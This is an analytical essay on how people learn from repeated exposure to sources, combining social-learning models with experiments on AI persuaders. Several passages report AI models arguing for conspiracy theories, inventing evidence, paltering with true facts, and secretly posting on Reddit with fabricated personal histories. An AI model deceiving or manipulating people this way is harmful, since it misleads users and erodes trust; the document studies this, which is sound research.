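Readers who lose interest in a source may still come across it occasionally. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), Denrell and March gave the name "hot stove effect" to the tendency to avoid whatever went badly at first. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends it to people who try an option less often but don't avoid it entirely. In one example, an option's results average zero in the long run. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first results averaged above zero, or only once more if they averaged below. About 59 per cent of learners end up with a negative average, because the first two results are two of only three after a bad start, but two of twelve after a good one.

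Bayesian learners take sample size into account, and their beliefs are right on average. Most of them still underrate an option if they sample it more after a good start, at least when the results and priors are normally distributed. But this bias disappears as samples accumulate, so someone who sees less of a truthful source can still learn from it. The long-run argument is much weaker when people stop seeing the source altogether.

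Learning can also stop while someone is still paying attention. In one of Harrison and colleagues' examples, customers are equally likely to buy at a certain price whether demand is strong or weak, so the seller learns nothing about demand from sales at that price. A seller who always picks the price that looks best for the next sale can get stuck there. A seller whose policy avoids such prices learns the truth exponentially fast. Similarly, a reader can occasionally return to an abandoned source with a question that a good source and a poor one would answer differently.

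### Groups in which nobody explores

Large groups can make these errors too, although one might expect somebody in them to try an unpopular source. Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) study customers who read each other's reviews and then each choose the option that looks best for them. They prove that these groups can fail badly to learn which option is better, even if every customer is Bayesian.

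Suppose, in the chatbot example, that all readers start out 50 per cent sure the chatbot is good, see everyone's ratings and care only about their own next answer. As soon as disappointing ratings outnumber satisfying ones by one, everybody leaves. A good chatbot loses all its readers this way with probability two-thirds, whether there are ten of them or ten million, because they all act on the same record. Each reader would benefit if somebody else tried the chatbot again, but none has a reason to do it.

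Differences of opinion help the group keep using a good chatbot. A single reader who starts 80 per cent sure that the chatbot is good will keep trying it until disappointing results outnumber good ones by four. If that reader keeps publishing ratings, the chance that the group permanently gives up on a good chatbot falls to 20 per cent.

### Passing on only the best argument

People also learn from what others choose to repeat. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) simulate this in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, using agents who combine evidence by Bayes' rule, agree on what each piece means and never count the same piece twice. Any disagreement between these agents must therefore come from evidence that has not reached all of them.

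In their demonstration, each of 50 agents starts with one random piece of evidence and can talk to all the others. If agents share evidence at random, all of it eventually reaches everyone and they agree. They also agree, but more slowly, if they mostly share whatever they heard last. But if each agent shares only the piece that best supports its current position, their beliefs stay scattered, because agents keep repeating their strongest argument to others who already know it and weaker evidence never circulates.

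The group can also end up believing the opposite of what its combined evidence supports. Suppose everyone starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the drug works. One strong report multiplies the odds that it works by 4. Four weaker reports, each known to a different person, each divide the odds by 1.5. Together, the five reports imply a probability of 44 per cent. If the strong report spreads first, people who knew none of the weaker reports rise to 80 per cent, and the four who each knew one rise to 73 per cent. Everyone now favours the drug, so they all pass on the strong report and nobody shares the weaker ones.

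Nobody in this example acts in bad faith or avoids opponents. Assaad and colleagues point out that giving one's best argument is a sensible way to save everybody's time. A chatbot that answers briefly has the same reason to lead with its strongest evidence, and if it gives millions of people the same answer, the weaker evidence may reach very few of them. The demonstration is a single run under each rule, so it shows that selective sharing can prevent agreement but not how often it does. In sparser networks, where agents hear from only a few others, random sharing takes longer to produce agreement and selective sharing leaves beliefs more scattered.

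Their other case study is more favorable to group discussion. Groups often become more extreme as they talk, but in most of the simulations this happened because the available evidence did lean one way and pooling it made that clear.

### Sources that never change their minds

Some participants in a belief contest never change their opinions, whatever they hear. In *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks* (2010), the economist Daron Acemoglu and three colleagues model them as stubborn agents, such as political parties or media outlets. Regular agents in the model adjust their opinions towards those of the people they meet. If the stubborn agents hold different opinions, the regular agents never reach a consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating.

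Suppose opinions about the drug range from 0 (it fails) to 1 (it works), and each conversation moves a listener halfway to the speaker's position. The speaker is chosen at random each time, with equal chances of being a truthful source fixed at 1 or a misleading source fixed at 0. The listener ends up above one-half after hearing the truthful source and below it after hearing the misleading one. Their opinion therefore keeps swinging however many conversations they have, and in the long run it is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale.

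Score opinions from 0, the misleading source's position, to 1, the truthful source's. If the truthful source speaks twice as often as the misleading one, the listener's average opinion is two-thirds. The listener's place in the network also matters. Suppose two friends spend half their time talking to each other, and the first spends the rest with the truthful source while the second spends it with the misleading one. The first friend's average opinion is then two-thirds, and the second's is one-third.

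Being right gives the truthful source no advantage in this model. It counts as one more stubborn agent, and its influence depends only on which people hear it and how often. In Bayesian models, by contrast, true claims have an advantage because they attract more supporting evidence. The difference arises because this model assumes that people average opinions without asking what supports them. That assumption fits someone absorbing attitudes from friends better than someone comparing drug trials.

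People can still be manipulated when they have evidence of their own. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?* (2021), Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius model people who learn both from their own observations and from each other, while a "principal", such as a company or a government, interferes. A society is susceptible if the principal can keep leading at least one member into choices that serve the principal and harm that member. This depends on the society's norms and network structure, and some networks are impervious.

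The principal exploits the averaging that makes crowds wise. Suppose 100 people each receive a rough estimate of a drug's success rate and then talk until they agree on the average. If their errors are independent, they mostly cancel out. But if the principal gives 20 of them the same figure, 10 points too low, the whole group settles about 2 points too low, however long it talks. The error is larger if those 20 are the people others listen to most.

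### What AI persuasion achieved in the 2026 midterms

These models do not show how many people an AI persuader reaches in practice. The American midterm elections of November 2026 are the best-documented case, and Tadepalli finds little sign in them of the persuasive power AI shows in laboratories.

The most informative figure comes from a campaign that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. According to a CBS News report that Tadepalli cites, 1.7 per cent of the people it targeted replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At these rates, a campaign that texted 100,000 people would get 1,700 replies and have 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

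Even a large effect on each listener produces a small average effect if few people listen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that conversations in the largest public experiment moved people by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. In one campaign that texted voters, the average movement among everyone texted would be 0.17 points if every voter who replied moved that far. Simon concludes that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. Simon also cites cost estimates by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that include the expense of reaching people. They put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving for a campaign but not a revolutionary one.

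Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, according to the Wesleyan Media Project. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this spending and lost heavily, and the Washington Post reported that polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI messaging should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed. But polls would already have counted anyone whom the advertisements persuaded early, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without them. An effect of a few tenths of a point would also be too small to detect given a four-point polling error. The advertisements also test the effect of cheap video production, which differs from the effect of a conversation that answers a voter's own doubts.

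Tadepalli's evidence on foreign influence operations comes from OpenAI's first report about groups that used its models. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads to real audiences. Several had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The report is good evidence that those five operations failed, but it was published in 2024 and gives little evidence of what operators with better models and more practice can do.

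In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers the same conflict between experiments and real-world events. Linch gives the apparent lack of real-world effects more weight than the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, somewhere between that of an ordinary person and that of an ordinary professional. Linch has "moderate uncertainty" about this estimate, partly because experiments may not elicit the models' full ability.

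Linch also describes a case in which AI persuaded people outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts changed minds more often than 98 per cent of human users, sometimes by inventing personal histories, such as being a rape victim. Users there had already asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to win their attention.

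### Low reach works against the truth too

The weak reach that makes misleading AI less worrying also limits truthful AI. Simon notes that the bottlenecks apply "for good and ill". A health department that texted accurate vaccine information to the same voters would have no obvious reason to expect a higher reply rate than the campaign's 1.7 per cent. Suppose everyone it texted started out 50 per cent confident in a true claim, and those who replied became certain of it while the rest didn't change their minds. Average confidence would rise by less than one percentage point.

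*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) generalises the point. It predicts that most people will go on following little political news, that AI will reinforce their existing habits more than it changes them, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce at scale. This forecast, made in May 2026 before the midterms, is based on what political scientists know about media and persuasion.

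If the forecast is right, people will often come out of a belief contest believing what they already believed. Truthful AI would then often fail to correct false beliefs, just as propagandists would often fail to dislodge true ones. A supporter of the long-run exposure argument cannot count the failure of AI propaganda as a success for the truth, because most people may have heard neither side.

### People who ask for themselves

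The strongest reply is that general-purpose assistants already have an audience, while propagandists have to find one. In the Pew survey that Kotran cites, 42 per cent of American adults used chatbots to search for information, about 25 times the share of voters who answered the campaign's texts. If the popular assistants are accurate, their reach is a real advantage for the truth, and nothing in the midterm evidence counts against it.

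NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test of what such users would hear. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July they put all 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States.

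On average, the chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were also less likely than ordinary search engines to leave a falsehood completely unchallenged. For a search engine, that meant every relevant link on the first page repeated the story uncritically. All six chatbots rejected the premise of the monastery question, which suggests that they can help users who already believe a false story as well as those who are just curious.

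Chatbots did worse in other tests. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in nearly 36 per cent of their answers about elections. The two results are compatible because NPR judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence, and a chatbot can correctly reject a false story while getting a date wrong.

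Neither test measured how many people ask such questions. Burn-Murdoch's test made its simulated users discuss all 61 political topics with chatbots. Google, whose search summaries NPR also tested, told NPR that queries like those in its test are "rare". Even if everyone in Pew's 42 per cent asked a chatbot about a false story they had come across, and the chatbots did as well as in NPR's test, just under a third of adults would receive a correction. The true share is probably far smaller, since searching for information includes looking up recipes and train times.

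AI summaries at the top of search results reach people who never chose to ask an AI. Google's appeared for 27 of NPR's 30 questions, and users cannot switch them off. The summaries debunked most of the false stories, but less often than the chatbots, which take more effort to use. They also left more falsehoods unchallenged than the ordinary search links did. Google's summaries usually debunked the story, while Microsoft Bing's usually failed to.

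Similarly, as chatbots have become readier to answer questions, they have exposed more people to both truth and falsehood. The Decoder reports that leading chatbots refused 31 per cent of NewsGuard's questions about false claims in August 2024 and none in August 2025. The share of answers that repeated the falsehood rose from 18 to 35 per cent. If the remaining answers were all debunks, their share rose too, from 51 to 65 per cent. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) attributes the change to developers who had their models answer more questions and gave them access to the web.

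Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for ten Western ones, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal avoids stating a falsehood, but it also leaves the user's belief unchanged. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that some of AI's largest political effects will come from states that control AI development and build their preferred accounts into it.

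Propagandists can also reach an honest chatbot's users by filling the web with material for it to find. A Lawfare article argues that the propaganda AI absorbs and repeats is a greater threat than the propaganda it creates. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR about a working paper in which AI tools gave more inaccurate answers when dubious sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. Wack and others have also found that published fact-checks can greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. Someone who publishes a careful correction may therefore reach many chatbot users who never read the correction itself.

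General-purpose assistants have another advantage over a specialist fact-checker: people who also need a chatbot for work and homework are less likely to abandon it altogether after an unwelcome answer about politics than the readers in the bandit example. But they can treat each subject as a separate lever. Someone may keep using a chatbot for spreadsheets every day but, after two disappointing answers about vaccines, never ask it about vaccines again.

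## Checking how long convergence takes

The last premise of the long-run exposure argument is that the evidence adds up before the belief has had its consequences. The convergence theorems set no deadline. For readers like those in the drug example, though, we can estimate the time by dividing the distance a reader has to cover on the log-odds scale by the drift:

reports needed = (final log-odds − starting log-odds) / drift per report.

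A reader who goes from 1 per cent to 99 per cent sure that the drug works increases their log-odds by 9.19. If 60 per cent of reports favour the truth, the drift is 0.081 per report, so the reader needs about 113 independent reports on average.

| Share of reports that favour the truth | Drift per report | Reports needed to go from 1% to 99% | Time at one report a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.76 | 5 | 5 weeks |
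| 75% | 0.55 | 17 | 4 months |
| 60% | 0.081 | 113 | 2 years |
| 55% | 0.020 | 458 | 9 years |
| 51% | 0.0008 | 11,500 | 220 years |

Reports that are right 51 per cent of the time have a tenth of the edge over chance that reports right 60 per cent of the time have, but a reader needs a hundred times as many to become equally confident. With a smaller edge, each report moves the reader less, and favourable reports outnumber unfavourable ones by less.

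Individual readers vary a lot around these averages. With the 60 per cent reports, about one reader in ten reaches 99 per cent within 60 reports, and another one in ten needs more than 185.

*Rational Groupthink* (Harel, Mossel and colleagues, 2014) measures speed by how fast a learner's chance of favouring the wrong answer shrinks. For someone learning alone, that chance shrinks exponentially, and in the drug example it eventually halves with every 34 further reports. If only 51 per cent of reports favoured the truth, each halving would take about 3,500 reports.

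### Copies of the same report

These figures assume that the reports are independent, but ten articles about one trial contain only one trial's worth of evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of sources with related errors is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For k sources whose errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula is

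effective number of sources = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. An answer counted as right if most of 100 human annotators had chosen it, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

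The problem also appears in forecasting, where outcomes show who was right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the formula, the three models together count as 1.2 independent forecasters. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Checking a chatbot's answer with two others therefore provides less confirmation than it seems to.

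Copying slows down a reader who allows for it and can badly mislead one who doesn't. Suppose ten trials of the drug each generate ten articles. Even though the drug works, most of the trials will go against it about one time in six. If the trials split six to four against the drug, a reader who starts at 50 per cent and counts ten trials becomes 69 per cent sure that it fails, while a reader who counts the articles as a hundred separate reports becomes 99.97 per cent sure.

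### Crowds that share conclusions

Harel and colleagues show that a large population may learn slowly even though it receives far more evidence than any one person. In their model, everyone receives a private report in each period and then chooses an action, such as whether to take the drug. They see what everyone else chose but not the reports behind those choices. If they pooled their reports, a thousand people would learn a thousand times as fast as one. When they see only each other's actions and the reports are normally distributed, a group of any size eventually learns more slowly than four people who pool their reports. For the drug reports, the paper's general bound also limits the group's long-run learning speed to that of just under four people pooling.

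The cause is called rational groupthink. By chance, the group may agree on the wrong action early on. Each member reasonably treats the others' agreement as strong evidence, and so needs unusually strong private reports to dissent. When nobody dissents, everyone becomes slightly more confident. If this goes on long enough, each member's private reports, taken alone, almost certainly favour the right action. The wrong consensus eventually breaks, but it can last a long time.

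A second result concerns crowds that grow while the total evidence per period stays fixed, so each person's share gets weaker. For any given number of periods, almost everyone in a large enough crowd keeps copying the first period's majority throughout, and that majority is right at most 84 per cent of the time. If they pooled their reports, they would be right 99.9 per cent of the time after nine periods.

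These results assume that everyone sees everyone else and cares only about the present period. Huang, Strack and Tamuz (2021), in *Learning in Repeated Interactions on Networks*, drop both assumptions and still find a limit on how fast people learn. If private reports are right 90 per cent of the time, people in a connected network never learn more than ten times as fast as one person alone, so a society of 1,000 wastes at least 99 per cent of its evidence. Brandl (2025), in *The Social Learning Barrier*, proves that the slowest learner's speed is limited whatever strategies people use, including rules of thumb. People who follow the crowd usually choose well but reveal nothing about their own evidence. To inform others, they would have to act on that evidence and make more mistakes.

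Brandl also considers people who can see their neighbours' evidence as well as their actions. The limit then depends on the size of the largest neighbourhood, so people who see more of each other's evidence can learn faster. A chatbot that tells users what most people believe would therefore speed up learning less than one that shows them the trials.

### Forgetting between reports

The calculations so far assume that readers keep everything they learn. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of the change in a reader's log-odds since the start fades before each new report. Progress stops when the amount that fades equals the 0.081 that a new report adds on average, which happens when the accumulated change is 0.081/0.05, or 1.62. A reader who began at 1 per cent, or log-odds of −4.60, levels off at about −2.97, or 4.9 per cent. Chance runs of reports will still move this reader's belief, mostly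 between about 1 and 15 per cent, but further exposure will not raise its average.

| Share of the change that fades between reports | Reader who starts at 50% levels off at | Reader who starts at 1% levels off at |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.97% | 97% |
| 2% | 98% | 37% |
| 5% | 83% | 5% |
| 10% | 69% | 2% |

When readers forget, the rate of exposure matters more than the total. If the effect of past reports fades by 5 per cent each week, a sceptic who reads one report a week levels off near 5 per cent confidence in the truth, while one who reads five a week levels off near 97 per cent. A reader may therefore end up further from the truth after a thousand reports over twenty years than after a hundred over five months.

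Experiments suggest that the effects of AI persuasion can fade quickly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that when researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI had kept only about 14 per cent of its immediate effect. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that a chatbot instructed to present social media favourably moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. If the rate of loss was constant, about 16 per cent of the remaining effect faded each week. A reader who started at 1 per cent and forgot at that rate would need about nine trial reports a week to stay at 50 per cent. The comparison is rough, because attitudes to social media are not log-odds and some corrections last longer. In an earlier experiment,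 AI dialogues reduced conspiracy beliefs for at least two months.

### Deadlines and changing answers

Elections, epidemics and wars set deadlines. Suppose a vote on funding the drug is 30 days away and voters read one impartial report a day. Of the voters who start out giving the drug a 10 per cent chance of working, about 58 per cent will think on polling day that it probably works, compared with only 18 per cent of those who start at 1 per cent. All of them would learn the truth eventually, but a misleading source only has to delay them for a month to affect the vote.

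In other cases the right answer changes. A treatment may stop working against a new strain of a disease, or a town may change hands during a war. In *Social learning in a changing world*, Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith (1998) model people who act one after another, each seeing one private report and all the earlier choices. If the right answer never changes, people eventually form a permanent herd, in which everyone ignores their own report and copies their predecessors, sometimes on the wrong choice. If the answer can change, old choices become less relevant and the herd breaks up. With reports that are right 60 per cent of the time and a 1 per cent chance of change after each person, no herd can last for more than about 32 people. If the chance of change is between 25 and 75 per cent, no herd forms.

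Change therefore helps people escape old mistakes, but it also limits how sure they can be. If there is a 5 per cent chance of change between drug reports, even an endless run of favourable reports can't make a Bayesian reader more than 91 per cent sure that the drug works now. Readers are then right to give old reports less weight, because those reports may describe a situation that no longer exists. In a similar model, Huang (2024) finds that people's actions change more often in the long run than the right answer does.

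Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) argue in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment* that a group's ability to keep up with a changing answer depends on the variety of its sources. They illustrate this with media outlets that all rely partly on one well-informed source. Suppose a drug helps 60 per cent of patients but the source says 70. If every outlet gives equal weight to the source and to its own independent research, their average is 65, and following more outlets will not remove the error.

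Now suppose half the outlets give the source a weight of 20 per cent, while the others give it 60. The first group averages 62 and the second 66. A reader who knows the weights can work out that the 4-point gap is 40 per cent of the source's error, so the error is 10 points and the true figure is 60. Readers who just average all the outlets get 64. Dasaratha and colleagues find that in a changing world, too, people need varied sources and an understanding of how those sources are related. Giving everyone better information can make the group's estimates worse if it makes everyone's information alike, which is a concern when many outlets and readers consult similar chatbots.

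### Weeks of exposure to AI

Most experiments on AI persuasion test one conversation, but a few now follow people for weeks. Velez and colleagues gave 3,160 registered voters a general-purpose chatbot. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots began to argue against their views on universal basic income whenever a natural opening came up. Eight weeks of this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations.

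The effect showed no clear sign of building up. Weekly surveys did not show it growing, and participants whose earlier conversations had suggested more openings for the argument had more than twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views did not shift further. This is some evidence against the idea that each exposure adds to the last, but exposure was low. Four in ten participants never encountered the argument. Those whose chatbots argued for a basic income averaged three such conversations in eight weeks, and at that rate 113 conversations would take almost six years.

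Recent exposure may matter more than the total. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within seven days. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data and warn against treating it as causal. The experiment also concerned a policy preference, so it cannot show whether repeated exposure favours true claims over false ones.

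*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) contains four weekly AI conversations from each of 770 Italian adults, on climate change, health misinformation or math anxiety. Participants rated how much each conversation had changed their opinion, but these ratings don't measure whether they became more accurate. The dataset also illustrates how hard it is to keep people exposed, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations.

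*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy over a month. In three sessions, 67 people judged whether news headlines and images were real or fake. In each session they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items without help.

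The chatbot raised accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points on the items people discussed with it. Their accuracy on new items, judged without help, fell by 15.3 points between the first session and the fourth week. Almost all of the fall came from fake items, and people recognised real news about as well as before. Repeated correction helped people with particular stories but did not make them better at judging the next ones. This matters for the long-run argument wherever new questions keep replacing old ones.

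The evidence that AI caused the decline is weak. Every participant used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether people would have become tired or careless anyway. The study used only 49 items, and of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded 10 more for failing attention checks. The chatbot's conversational style may also matter, since people whose chatbots had asked more guiding questions tended to do better later without help, though this correlation was exploratory.

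The effects of exposure to falsehoods can also accumulate. Rani and colleagues review research on the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a statement makes it easier to process and so makes it seem truer. Even people who know the relevant facts are susceptible. A Bayesian reader would learn nothing from hearing the same claim again from the same source. But if each repetition of a false claim moved a reader a fifth as much as one trial report, each would cancel the average effect of one impartial report. The same mechanism should help true statements, so it favours whichever side repeats its claims more.

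### Evidence that anyone can look up

An optimist can reply that nobody needs to remember 113 reports. On a settled factual question, the evidence accumulates in public, and a chatbot can retrieve it whenever someone asks. A reader who trusted an accurate summary of 100 independent trials, 60 of which favoured the drug, would go from 1 to 97 per cent in one step. Forgetting would hardly matter, because the reader could ask again just before deciding. The crowd's slow learning would hardly matter either, because it comes from people seeing each other's actions without the evidence behind them.

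The month-long study partly supports this reply. Even in the fourth week, when unaided accuracy was at its lowest, the chatbot raised accuracy by 26 points on the items people discussed with it. But Rani and colleagues had removed the six items their system got wrong, so the study shows the benefit of help that is reliably right.

The reply works best for questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, where the answer is stable, the evidence is plentiful and people can look it up before they act. It is much weaker early in an epidemic. If only ten small trials of a treatment exist, even a complete and accurate archive of their results will favor the wrong conclusion about one time in six, and a chatbot that retrieves it perfectly will repeat the error to everyone who asks.

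## Checking the theory against experiments with AI persuaders

Experiments on AI persuasion measure what people believe before and after a conversation with an AI that argues for an assigned position. In some, the AI argues only for the truth. Others also have it argue for falsehoods, which tests whether truthful arguments change people's beliefs more per conversation. If they don't, more exposure to both sides gives no reason to expect the truth to win.

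### An AI that argues against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to rebut that evidence. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where Costello works, belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and participants were nearly as sceptical two months later. Many psychologists had doubted that facts could do much against conspiracy theories, because they thought believers held them to satisfy psychological needs.

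This result supports the premise about starting beliefs and suggests that facts caused the drop in belief. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested several other explanations and found that none was necessary for a large effect. When researchers told people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, belief still fell by 9.1 points, not detectably less than usual. In a related experiment that AIhub describes, the arguments persuaded even people who thought they were talking to a human expert, so deference to machines cannot be the whole explanation.

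But the AI in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy, so the results cannot show whether its claims persuaded people because they were true or because they looked like facts.

### The same conversation in both directions

In their 2026 study of 3,996 Americans, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about, meaning they rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. An automated fact-check classed 91 per cent of the theories as false and 2 per cent as true.

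The first of four experiments used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with instructions to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| AI persuader | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | Share of its claims for the theory that were false |
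|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, the difference in persuasiveness between arguing for and against conspiracy theories was small and not statistically significant. Among the newer models, Gemini was better at arguing against them, while Claude was better at arguing for them. GPT-5.2, another newer model, mostly refused to argue for them.

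The truthful AI had one advantage that the averages don't show, which is that it caused more large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. The pattern was the same with the newer models. The misleading AI persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the truthful one got a smaller number to abandon it. This matters if people act on a belief only once they are fairly sure of it, as when someone refuses a vaccine.

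The experiments found little sign that misleading people damaged the AI's reputation. In the first experiment, participants rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after hearing the arguments for it. A pooled analysis of all four experiments found higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theories, so the direction of this difference is uncertain.

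People who already trusted AI shifted their views further in whichever direction it argued, while frequent AI users shifted less. Political identification made no reliable difference.

### Limiting an AI to accurate claims

The instruction to be accurate reduced the misleading AI's effect by about two-thirds and left the truthful AI's effect almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the about 15 per cent of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the conspiracy, it still had 64 per cent of the standard version's effect.

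The experiment confirms that filtered evidence can mislead people even when it is accurate, although instructing the AI to be accurate made this harder. In all three GPT-4o experiments, most of what the AI said in favour of a conspiracy was accurate. When the standard version argued for a conspiracy theory, belief rose by 11.5 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations, about as much as across all of them. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression, as the advocate against the drug did.

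GPT-5.2 behaved much as if it already had such an instruction. When the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of conversations and refused in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14 points, and only 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three newer models complied in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations.

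In a belief contest, the truthful side may be the only one to accept a rule against lying, so the fairest comparison is between the honest GPT-4o arguing against conspiracies, which lowered belief by 11.0 points, and the versions that could lie for them, which raised it by 11.9 and 13.6. These figures come from separate experiments, and the differences are small. They suggest that honesty does little to reduce a truthful AI's persuasiveness but gives it no clear advantage over a rival that lies.

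### Quizzes with a known answer

Most conspiracy theories are false, so an AI arguing for one is usually defending a claim that is both false and stranger than the alternative. Quizzes avoid this problem because researchers can have an AI argue for the right or wrong answer to the same question. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave 888 people a ten-question quiz with rewards for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human persuader. Both kinds of persuader argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others.

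People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. Accuracy rose to 82.4 per cent when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Deception had the larger effect in percentage points, but there were also more right answers to spoil (about 70 in a hundred) than wrong ones to correct (about 30). The truthful persuader corrected a net 41 per cent of the errors, while the deceptive one spoiled a net 22 per cent of the right answers.

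Which side had the advantage therefore depends on how we measure it. If we convert the share of right answers to log-odds, the scale used for the drug reports, the truthful persuader added 0.69 and the deceptive one subtracted 0.65, so their effects were almost equal. In a second experiment with DeepSeek v3, the truthful persuader added 0.51 and the deceptive one subtracted 0.80, so deception had the larger effect.

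People gave the answer the persuader argued for more often when the persuader was Claude than when it was a human. The difference was larger for wrong answers (10 percentage points) than for correct ones (3 points).

Repeated contact made the deceptive AI less persuasive. The share of people who gave the wrong answer Claude argued for fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, or 14 points from the first question to the tenth. There was no significant fall when Claude argued for right answers, and the pattern was the same for DeepSeek. People also followed Claude's advice less often after they had caught it arguing for something false, meaning that they had stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer despite its arguments. These findings were exploratory, but they are the best evidence here that exposure can favour the truth.

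### Learning whom to trust

That kind of learning requires people to recognise a false claim. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested what happens when nobody tells them a claim is false. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, typically getting about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI. In the first four conversations, the AI always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. Some participants were told the right answer after each conversation, while others were never told.

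In the fifth conversation, the AI always argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often it changed their mind.

| Fifth question | Did participants learn the right answers? | After four right answers from the AI | After four wrong answers from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| One they had right and felt sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
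| One they had right and felt sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

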